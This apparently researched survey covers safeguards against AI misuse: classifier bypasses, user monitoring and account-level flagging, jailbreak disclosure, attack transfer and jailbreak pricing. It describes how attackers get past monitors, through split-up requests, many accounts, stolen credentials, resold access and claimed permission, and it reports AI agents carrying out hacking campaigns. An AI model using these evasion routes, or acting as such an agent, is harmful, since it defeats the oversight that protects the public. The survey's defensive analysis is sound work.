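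Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that the bypass was serious. The order gave no details of the security concern, and the demonstration the company reviewed involved a few minor, already publicly known vulnerabilities. In later tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit.

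The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* sets out the government's side. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If attackers could easily get past those safeguards, the public version would pose a similar risk, and a government might reasonably step in as it would with other dangerous technologies. This argument depends on how much the bypass unlocked. The tests on other models suggest it unlocked little, though Anthropic ran them and had a strong interest in the result.

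According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Users worldwide regained access on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic trained it in about two weeks while working with the government, which is good evidence that developers can repair a classifier quickly once they know about a specific bypass. The repair also made the model flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If developers patch each new bypass this way, false positives will accumulate unless they also keep refining the classifier.

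Refining a classifier takes longer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because a broad classifier was quicker to build and waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with advice from experts, generating new data and retraining. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, reports about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology questions. The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and ambiguous research requests, but it published no figure for the harm missed.

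By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which delayed some launches. Its chief executive disclosed the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". So although a developer can fix a known bypass within weeks, raising the general standard of its classifiers may take long enough to delay a product.

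### Coverage, dual-use requests and split-up tasks

A classifier screens only for the subjects in its written policy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the system from Kramár and colleagues covers cyberattacks. Someone who jailbreaks a model to write fraudulent emails would trigger neither system. Developers can extend the policy to more subjects, but each new subject adds false positives.

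Coverage within a subject can also be too narrow. For years, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a small selection of questions about biological weapons. By the launch of Fable 5, the company was no longer confident that this was enough, because it was more worried about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Doctors use that virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

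A more accurate classifier would not remove this difficulty, because a medical researcher and an attacker may send exactly the same request, and any threshold would then block both or allow both. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

Anthropic's Fable 5 passes ambiguous requests to a weaker model, so a researcher still gets some help and an attacker gains less. Anthropic also lets verified professionals apply for versions with fewer restrictions. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey by a policy research organisation, counts such access control as a separate safeguard. These measures reduce the disruption that a broad classifier causes to legitimate work, but they do not eliminate it. In August, Fable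 5 still switched to a weaker model for virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

An attacker can also split a harmful project into questions that are each harmless on their own. Exchange classifiers help when the questions are in one conversation, because they score each answer in context. They offer little protection if the attacker spreads the questions over many conversations or accounts. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not fully solve the problem even for multi-turn conversations.

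Sharma and colleagues' reasoning about who poses the greatest danger partly answers this objection. They worry most about people without expertise, who need detailed and reliable answers at almost every step because they cannot spot errors themselves. Dividing a weapons project into innocent questions and reassembling the answers requires much of the knowledge they lack. This argument is weaker against the well-resourced attackers who led Anthropic to widen its biology classifiers, because those attackers can hire experts to divide the project. Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days for Fable 5 and its other most capable models, partly to find attacks that extend over many requests.

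## The case for monitoring users and responding to misuse

Finding split-up projects is only one reason to keep and review traffic. Supporters of monitoring expect attackers to break any model eventually, so they want every attempt to be visible and risky for the attacker, who could, for example, lose an account, anonymity or freedom.

Recent tests support that expectation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

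### A plan for models that attackers can break

The fullest statement of the position is Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 essay written mostly by Ryan Greenblatt. He considers a company selling access to a dangerous model that resists jailbreaks no better than GPT-4 or Claude 2 did. A small team without top experts wants to use the model to build a biological weapon. Greenblatt assumes the team would need at least hundreds of answers, and possibly thousands, while the company only has to notice one of the requests to identify the account.

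If the company catches each harmful request with probability q, and the team has to send n of them, the chance of catching the team is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of flagging each harmful request, it has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one in 100, so even a monitor that misses most harmful requests could be good enough. Greenblatt assumes it would also flag one harmless request in a thousand, which he thinks is few enough for people to check.

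The result depends heavily on n. With ten requests, P falls to 40%, and Greenblatt acknowledges that between one and 30 very good answers might be enough to be dangerous, though he doubts it. The formula also treats every request as a fresh chance to catch the team, but an attacker who finds a wording that reliably fools the monitor can keep using it. If one team in ten has such a wording, the company will catch at most 90% of teams. And if 200 teams try, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70% even when P is 99.4%. To address this last problem, Greenblatt proposes setting a limit in advance. For example, if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models, the company would shut the service or spend much more on reviewing requests.

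His plan is meant to stop attackers from finding a wording that works reliably. Several different models would check the traffic, some given only the request, only the answer or a paraphrase. An attacker would have to fool the main model and all the monitors, and would have little chance to practise before being banned. The company would leave biology out of its general model and offer it through a separate service, at perhaps five times the price, to customers who had shown a passport. Experts would read the most suspicious 1% or so of requests. Anyone they caught would lose access permanently, and the company would refer suspected terrorists to the FBI.

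Greenblatt proposes testing the plan with a team of biology and language-model experts. They would know its outline and could practise on a copy built from open models, as a real attacker could. The plan passes if any attempt to send about 50 varied harmful requests has a very high probability of getting the team caught.

Monitoring for hacking would have to work differently. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model does harm mainly by making their work cheaper. Greenblatt estimates that the company might keep damage below $100 million just by keeping the number of harmful requests below about 100,000, so monitoring could miss many requests and still succeed. But the company cannot easily move programming to a separate service, so it would have to monitor its main product and might not be able to require identification from every user.

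Monitoring users and responding to misuse doesn't work for open-weight models. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, a reader pointed out that dangerous open models will become cheaper to produce as hardware and algorithms improve. Greenblatt replied that he hoped to prevent the release of such models.

### Repeated queries against image classifiers

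Before chatbots became common, researchers proposed catching attackers by the pattern of their queries. An attacker with only black-box access to an image classifier can estimate its gradient by sending many slightly different copies of a picture and noting how the answers change. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed storing a compact fingerprint of each picture a user submits. The system compares each new fingerprint with the most similar earlier ones and flags the user if the fingerprints are too close. Ordinary users rarely send long runs of nearly identical pictures, so such a run reveals the attacker even if each picture looks normal.

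A similar pattern appears in some attacks on language models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one will work. Comparing queries is less useful when the attacker has already searched for a working version on another model. It also misses a harmful project made up of questions that look nothing alike. To detect such a project, the provider has to judge what the conversations are about.

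### Asking the model to assess its own conversations

Monitoring starts with a score for each conversation. Anthropic already had separate classifiers for different kinds of harm when it began using a method called self-assessment in June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, the conversation's priority for human review and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation.

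Self-assessment takes little computation because the model's intermediate results from the conversation are still in memory. If the conversation has 10,000 tokens, and the instruction to assess it and the assessment together have 100, the model processes only those 100 new tokens. A separate classifier would have to process all 10,000 first.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, which also makes mistakes. If the stronger classifier caught only 80% of real misuse, and self-assessment caught none of the rest, the true detection rate of self-assessment would be 62%. But self-assessment may also catch misuse that other classifiers miss. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed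 large-scale misuse that no other method had identified.

They also expect self-assessment to improve with each new model, since the same model holds the conversation and judges it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post about tests of misuse detectors, similarly argues that detection is a capability, so developers could use more powerful models to catch subtle misuse. Its authors had no access to the leading companies' monitoring systems and call for much more thorough study of how well such systems withstand attack.

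O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model judging the conversation is the one the attacker has just fooled. The jailbreak is still in the conversation Claude assesses and may distort the assessment too. A small separate classifier is worse at interpreting the conversation, but the attacker has to fool it as well. The published percentages don't resolve this objection because they don't show how self-assessment performs against jailbreaks designed to defeat it. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with independent controls, and Anthropic uses it alongside its other classifiers.

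### From flagged conversations to flagged accounts

Like a classifier that blocks answers, a monitor raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and self-assessment's published rates hold for real misuse. Self-assessment would flag about 780 of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100,000. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Checking every flag would take people about 3,400 hours at two minutes each.

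Combining flags by account removes most of these false alarms. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 conversations each. An account with only harmless conversations has an 18% chance of getting at least one flag. Its chance of getting three or more is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 · 0.01 · 0.99¹⁹ − 190 · 0.01² · 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.001

The three subtracted terms are the chances of exactly zero, one and two flags. If the provider reviews only accounts with at least three flags, it will review about one harmless account in a thousand, or 500 in total. The next table shows the results of the same rule for accounts that contain misuse.

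| Harmful conversations out of 20 | Chance of at least three flags |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% |

If the 1,000 harmful conversations come from 100 accounts with ten each, the provider will find nearly all of those accounts, and about one in six of the accounts it reviews will have misused the model. If they come from 1,000 accounts with one each, it will find about 12 of them. The rule works well against persistent misuse but poorly against someone who asks a single dangerous question or spreads the questions over many accounts.

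The calculation also assumes that false flags are independent, but they tend to cluster among certain users. A security engineer may trigger the monitor in every other conversation, while a novelist never does. If all the false flags came from 2% of users, each with half of their conversations flagged, nearly all of those users would reach three flags. The provider would then review about 10,000 harmless accounts instead of 500, and most would belong to professionals with good reasons for their questions.

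The simplest way to combine flags is to count them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a more informative method, hierarchical summarisation, which the company uses to monitor possible cyberattacks and Claude's use of computers. A model summarises each interaction, and a further step analyses the summaries together for signs of trouble across the account. This can reveal, for example, an automated propaganda campaign in which each post would look acceptable alone. Anthropic also compares accounts with typical usage, looks for sudden spikes in activity, and watches social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums.

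### Human review, bans and identity checks

Reviewers then decide whether a flagged account belongs to an attacker, a professional or someone whose requests the system misinterpreted. Priority scores help them read the most serious cases first. Greenblatt also proposes that they check some requests at random, including at least a few from every user, because reviewers who read only flagged requests can't discover what the monitor misses.

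When Anthropic finds misuse, it can warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. Reviewers and automated systems sometimes make mistakes, and Anthropic has reversed some bans on appeal. A ban also achieves little if the attacker can open another account in a few minutes. Identity checks make that harder, and they give investigators a name. Greenblatt would also use them to check whether new applicants are connected to people the company has already banned.

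How well an identity check works depends on who carries it out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic judged that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers. People whom Anthropic had not vetted could therefore ask as many questions as Greenblatt thought a weapons project might need, without the classifiers that protected the public service. The number of exchanges is not evidence that anyone misused the model.

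### Retraining filters on new attacks

Monitoring also helps prevent repeat attacks, because each jailbreak it finds can become training data. Researchers call this rapid response. In the version Anthropic described in 2025, the company generates artificial jailbreaks similar to the one it found and trains a new classifier on them, so that the classifier learns to recognise variations as well as the original. The training data also needs harmless examples, or the classifier may block too much, as Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 did.

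Greenblatt proposed automating much of this work. A system would read the forums where people share jailbreaks, test the latest ones and generate training data for the filter, and a person would approve the update. The company would also search its recent traffic for similar requests, to find people who had used the jailbreak before anyone reported it. He warned that attackers might try to weaken the filter by corrupting its training data, for example by posting fake jailbreaks.

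How quickly developers can fix jailbreaks depends on whether they can generalise from a few cases. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in two weeks, which supports their view in the case of a known bypass. Until the repair is ready, however, anyone else who knows the jailbreak can use it, and developers have to start again when a different kind of jailbreak appears.

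### Reports of jailbreaks from outsiders

A jailbreak that gets past both the model and its monitors leaves no flag in the logs, so the provider may learn of it only when an outsider reports it. Government testers are one source of such reports. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an automated system the testers built to improve attacks step by step. The system turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic then used to strengthen its defences.

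Independent researchers have a harder time reporting jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to do so in August 2026. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to be admitted to a paid programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's programme barred participants from discussing jailbreaks elsewhere without its consent, even after they had been repaired, and neither company's agreement clearly allowed a researcher to warn other developers whose models had the same weakness. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks that anyone could join without signing such an agreement.

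Other developers offered less. Google directed people to feedback buttons inside its products, which didn't let them describe a method and didn't guarantee a response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging such reports, since a record that a company knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence.

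They propose year-round reporting programmes with published standards for judging severity, followed later by an independent clearinghouse. It would receive reports, notify every affected company at once and keep details secret for a limited time while the companies fixed the problems. Software security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's existing process.

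Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in better treatment for testers, because Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But their account of the missing channels is specific and easy to check. Developers also have a good reason for some secrecy, since publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes the flaw would help attackers. A temporary embargo would address that concern and still let researchers publish later.

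### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. The company concluded that a suspected state-sponsored group was using it to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, and that Claude was carrying out most of the operation on its own. Anthropic spent about ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. The attackers broke into a small number of their targets before the company disrupted the campaign.

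Monitoring stopped a capable attacker here after the model's refusals had failed, and it gave victims a warning they might not otherwise have had. It did not prevent the first intrusions, and a ban cannot recover stolen data. Delay matters more with AI agents because they work quickly. If an attacker sends 50 harmful requests a day and a reviewer takes two days to reach the first flag, the attacker will have 100 answers before the ban, even if the monitor flagged the first request. Greenblatt proposes pausing accounts with several flagged requests until someone has reviewed them, but this also interrupts harmless users whom the monitor flags by mistake.

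### Many accounts, stolen credentials and resold access

Account-level detection works less well when an account doesn't correspond to one person. An attacker who spreads 100 harmful requests evenly across 50 accounts sends only two from each, so a rule that requires three flags would rarely trigger. Providers therefore try to link accounts by their activity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) argues that this requires keeping data for a meaningful period, because the most sophisticated misuse may consist of many tasks spread over different sessions and accounts. Anthropic described such a campaign in September 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the campaign targeted about 50 organisations, and that one AI agent assigned attack tasks to others and kept stolen passwords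 and other credentials between sessions.

Some attackers use accounts stolen from legitimate companies. Identity checks don't catch this, because the real customer has already passed them, and a ban would cut off the victim. The provider has to notice unusual activity, such as an insurance company's account being used to look for ways into other companies' networks.

Resold access causes a related problem, because a reseller can pass one identity check and then forward requests from thousands of strangers through the same account. With 10,000 harmless conversations and a false-positive rate of 1%, the account would collect about 100 false flags, so a fixed limit of three flags would be useless. A few real attackers would barely change the total. The provider could forbid resale or require resellers to identify their own customers, but it would first have to find the resellers' accounts.

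### Privacy and zero data retention

Monitoring across conversations requires storing them. Greenblatt thought that privacy concerns might block his plan for dealing with hacking, and suggested telling customers that requests to powerful models are not private, much like emails to a contractor. Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot accept that, because they are legally required to protect the information they handle. Many had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider deletes each request and answer after processing.

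On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring these customers to accept 30-day retention to use its most capable models. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could gain access in certain cases, such as when an automated system flagged potential harm. A tamper-proof log recorded each access. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but it still considered retention essential.

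OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) previewed a different design, called Private Safety Processing. Either the customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted and the customer holds the keys. Automated checks look for patterns across conversations and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI uses this information to decide whether to act, and a customer that wants to appeal can share the conversation.

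Two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 with zero retention until the system was ready, temporarily giving up the monitoring across requests that it had called essential. The system entered public beta in late November 2026. Customers keep their conversations in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, and automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. When these systems find something, they create a report Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security team investigates. No one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

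Having the customer carry out the human review answers much of the privacy objection, and the customer's own staff are well placed to recognise a stolen account or an employee's unusual behaviour. However, this review is weak if the people responsible for the misuse control the customer's security team. Restricting the system to eligible organisations reduces that risk but makes the initial vetting more important.

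The design also limits rapid response. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic will not use the stored conversations to train models or classifiers. If an attacker uses a new jailbreak through one of these customers, the monitor may catch the misuse, but Anthropic cannot read the jailbreak and train a filter against it unless the customer shares it.

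## Do cheaper gradient attacks lower the price of breaking deployed systems?

Most leading models have private weights, so an attacker who wants to use gradients against them has to search for an attack on an open-weight model and hope it transfers to the closed one. Some researchers think such attacks often transfer, in which case cheaper searches also make closed systems cheaper to break. Others argue that attackers break closed systems by other means, so the cost of gradient attacks matters little.

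### Transfer from open models to closed ones

Several 2026 papers measured how well strings from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) transfer to other models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* did so on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* took prompt injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on other models. Where the table gives two figures for an injection, the second is for a string tuned on several tasks at once.

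| Target model | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Jailbreak | 98.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Jailbreak | 31.3% |
| GPT-4o | Jailbreak | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jailbreak | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 | Jailbreak | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B (open, same family) | Injection | 24.7%, 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Injection | 1.9%, 7.7% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Injection | Below 2% |

Better search methods have not changed this pattern. *TAO-Attack* (2026) tuned one suffix on the open model Vicuna-7B and succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. Adam Gleave of the testing organisation FAR.AI said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that transfer works less well now because companies train their models in increasingly different ways. Attackers therefore struggle to find an open model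 that resembles the closed target. His explanation fits Zou and colleagues' suspicion that their strings worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

Extra computation does little to improve transfer. In the test between two Qwen models described earlier, success levelled off at 15%. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) reports a similar limit for attacks that alter images in school-style exercises to make AI models choose a particular answer. The paper used substitute models to calculate the changes. On five closed GPT models, the best settings produced the chosen answer 8.7% of the time on average, and 100 attack steps did no better than 50. Cheaper computation can't help attackers much if they gain nothing from using twice as much of it.

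An attacker can still run many separate searches and try each result. If a search costs c and a share t of the results transfer, then

cost per success ≈ c / t

and the attacker has to make about 1/t attempts on the closed system. At Claude Sonnet 4's rate of 1.3%, a search that costs $1 gives a price of about $75 per success. A search ten times as cheap lowers the price to $7.50, but the attacker still has to send about 75 requests that the provider can see. This calculation is also kind to the attacker, because it treats each attempt as a fresh chance. In *CASCADE*'s tests, repeated attempts raised the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 only to 2%.

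The case for transfer is stronger for other kinds of attack. The introduction to a September 2026 podcast, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, mentions jailbreaks from small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but gives no success rates. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* presents a method that targets the meaning of an answer rather than its exact words. It succeeded on 18.7% of requests to GPT-5, while GCG and six other attacks all scored zero. One result on one closed model is weak evidence, but it suggests GCG's low rates may partly reflect its reliance on odd strings.

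Transfer also depends on the request. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 10,000 suffixes per model and found that transfer was more common for requests that only weakly triggered the internal activity associated with refusal. An average success rate can therefore hide a group of requests for which attacks succeed much more often than for the rest.

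Attacks can also transfer between closed models from the same developer. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to tune injections that plant instructions in an agent's memory, then tried them unchanged on GPT-5. Success fell from 80% to 70% with one type of memory and from 85% to zero with another. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections against GPT-5.6 Terra. Training raised the attacker's success rate within ten attempts from 6.1% to 45.0%, but the same attacker reached only 7.3% on the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither attack used the target's gradients. In both cases, querying the larger model was too expensive for the researchers to attack it directly, so the price of queries limited them more than the price of gradients.

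### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The best evidence that attackers can do without gradients is FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or a document to complete. Another 21 add context or pressure, 17 change the form of the text, and 6 are follow-up messages. Few of the techniques work alone, but they can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had chosen. None used gradients, and all were fixed in advance rather than adapted to the model's answers.

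They tested the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical details, which experts had reviewed for harmfulness. The other half were less technical but stated a plainly harmful purpose.

The researchers first tested each combination on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 more, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tested it on all 72. They called it a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72. Automated judges counted an answer as a success if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. In a check against human labels on 600 answers, the judges wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes, so the counts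 of jailbreaks are probably too low.

Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the tester's 500, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set contained any for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The gap between companies seems to come more from effort than from any secret technique. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology even on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gleave explains that developers started with biological weapons and that safeguards usually need about a year of refinement. Such improvements can be narrow. The tester's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

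FAR.AI turned these results into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under this standard, a model must not reliably give usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks when someone uses a known technique or an easily found combination of them. The standard asks only for defences that other developers already run in their products, such as monitoring the model's reasoning and filtering both requests and answers. Passing is therefore only weak evidence that a model is secure, though a failure strongly suggests that its developer neglected safeguards.

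### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI calculated the headline prices by dividing what it spent on each model during random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000. For cyberattacks alone, the price for Grok was $24. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the $58 attack as working in every domain tested, but the technical report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

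A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They imagined someone who screens each combination on eight requests and then confirms the promising ones on a larger sample. In simplified notation,

price = c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (1 / w) · r

where c is the cost of one test, s is the share of combinations that pass the screen, and w is the average chance that a combination passes both stages. The attacker needs 103 tests to be reasonably sure that a jailbreak clears the 75% mark. The factor r is at least 1 and corrects for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

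Suppose a test costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, 2% pass both stages and r is 2. The attacker runs an average of 17.5 tests per combination, which costs about 88 cents, and tries an average of 50 combinations to find one that passes both stages. The total is about $44, and multiplying by r to correct for duplicates raises it to about $88. The next table gives FAR.AI's estimates by this method.

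| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

Without the quick screen, the prices for the first four domains rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. The models rank in the same order under every method, but the order of the domains changes. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by simple division but the most expensive of the four in the table.

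For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is a statistical lower bound of $14,200 in every domain. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would, so an attacker would need more than 330 tries on average. The bound is the same wherever FAR.AI found no working combination, including biology on Grok, so it depends on the amount of testing and can't be used to rank these models by strength.

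These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and picks combinations at random. They exclude the labour of building the toolkit and the cost of replacing banned accounts. They also don't account for skill, which matters far more. On Grok, 77% of the tester's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones, so a skilled attacker would usually succeed with the first or second choice.

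Against the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, skilled attackers would use methods that adapt to the target's responses. FAR.AI excluded these methods, including GCG, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. The leaderboard therefore doesn't show whether cheaper gradients would lower the price of breaking either model. Grok and Gemini are already so cheap to break without gradients that a faster GCG would hardly matter.

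### Expert hours and success per attempt

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, measures a model's resistance by how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The team took about ten minutes to break the first, using a public attack it already knew, and more than seven hours to break the second, but it had still broken every model it had tested.

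These times varied as much within one model as between models. On one model, a jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests took about five hours, while one for other harmful requests took about ten minutes. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards. In a contest the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in their robustness.

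Davies acknowledges that hours are a rough measure because they depend on who is attacking. His team also improved its methods over the period, so the rise from minutes to hours may understate how much the defences improved. By July 2026, Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break the best OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 70 attempts for one success on chemical weapons with Astra and about 18 with Neon. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for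 Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are for single breaks, which are much easier to achieve than jailbreaks that work on three-quarters of a domain.

Attackers also do better when they can respond to a refusal. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-message attacks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026), single prompts succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-message attacks between 7.9% and 88.3%. A transferred suffix is normally a single prompt, so it lacks this advantage.

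Even the companies with the strongest results on the leaderboard do not stop every attack. The US Government Accountability Office covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each produced a workable plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid in under 12 hours. Getting a single plan is easier than finding a universal jailbreak, but a single plan may be all that some attackers want.

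### What attackers typed

Cisco's threat research group, Talos, studied what some attackers did in practice, using chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that they mostly used closed models. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) reports finding no sophisticated encoding or technical tricks. Most of the time, the attackers simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

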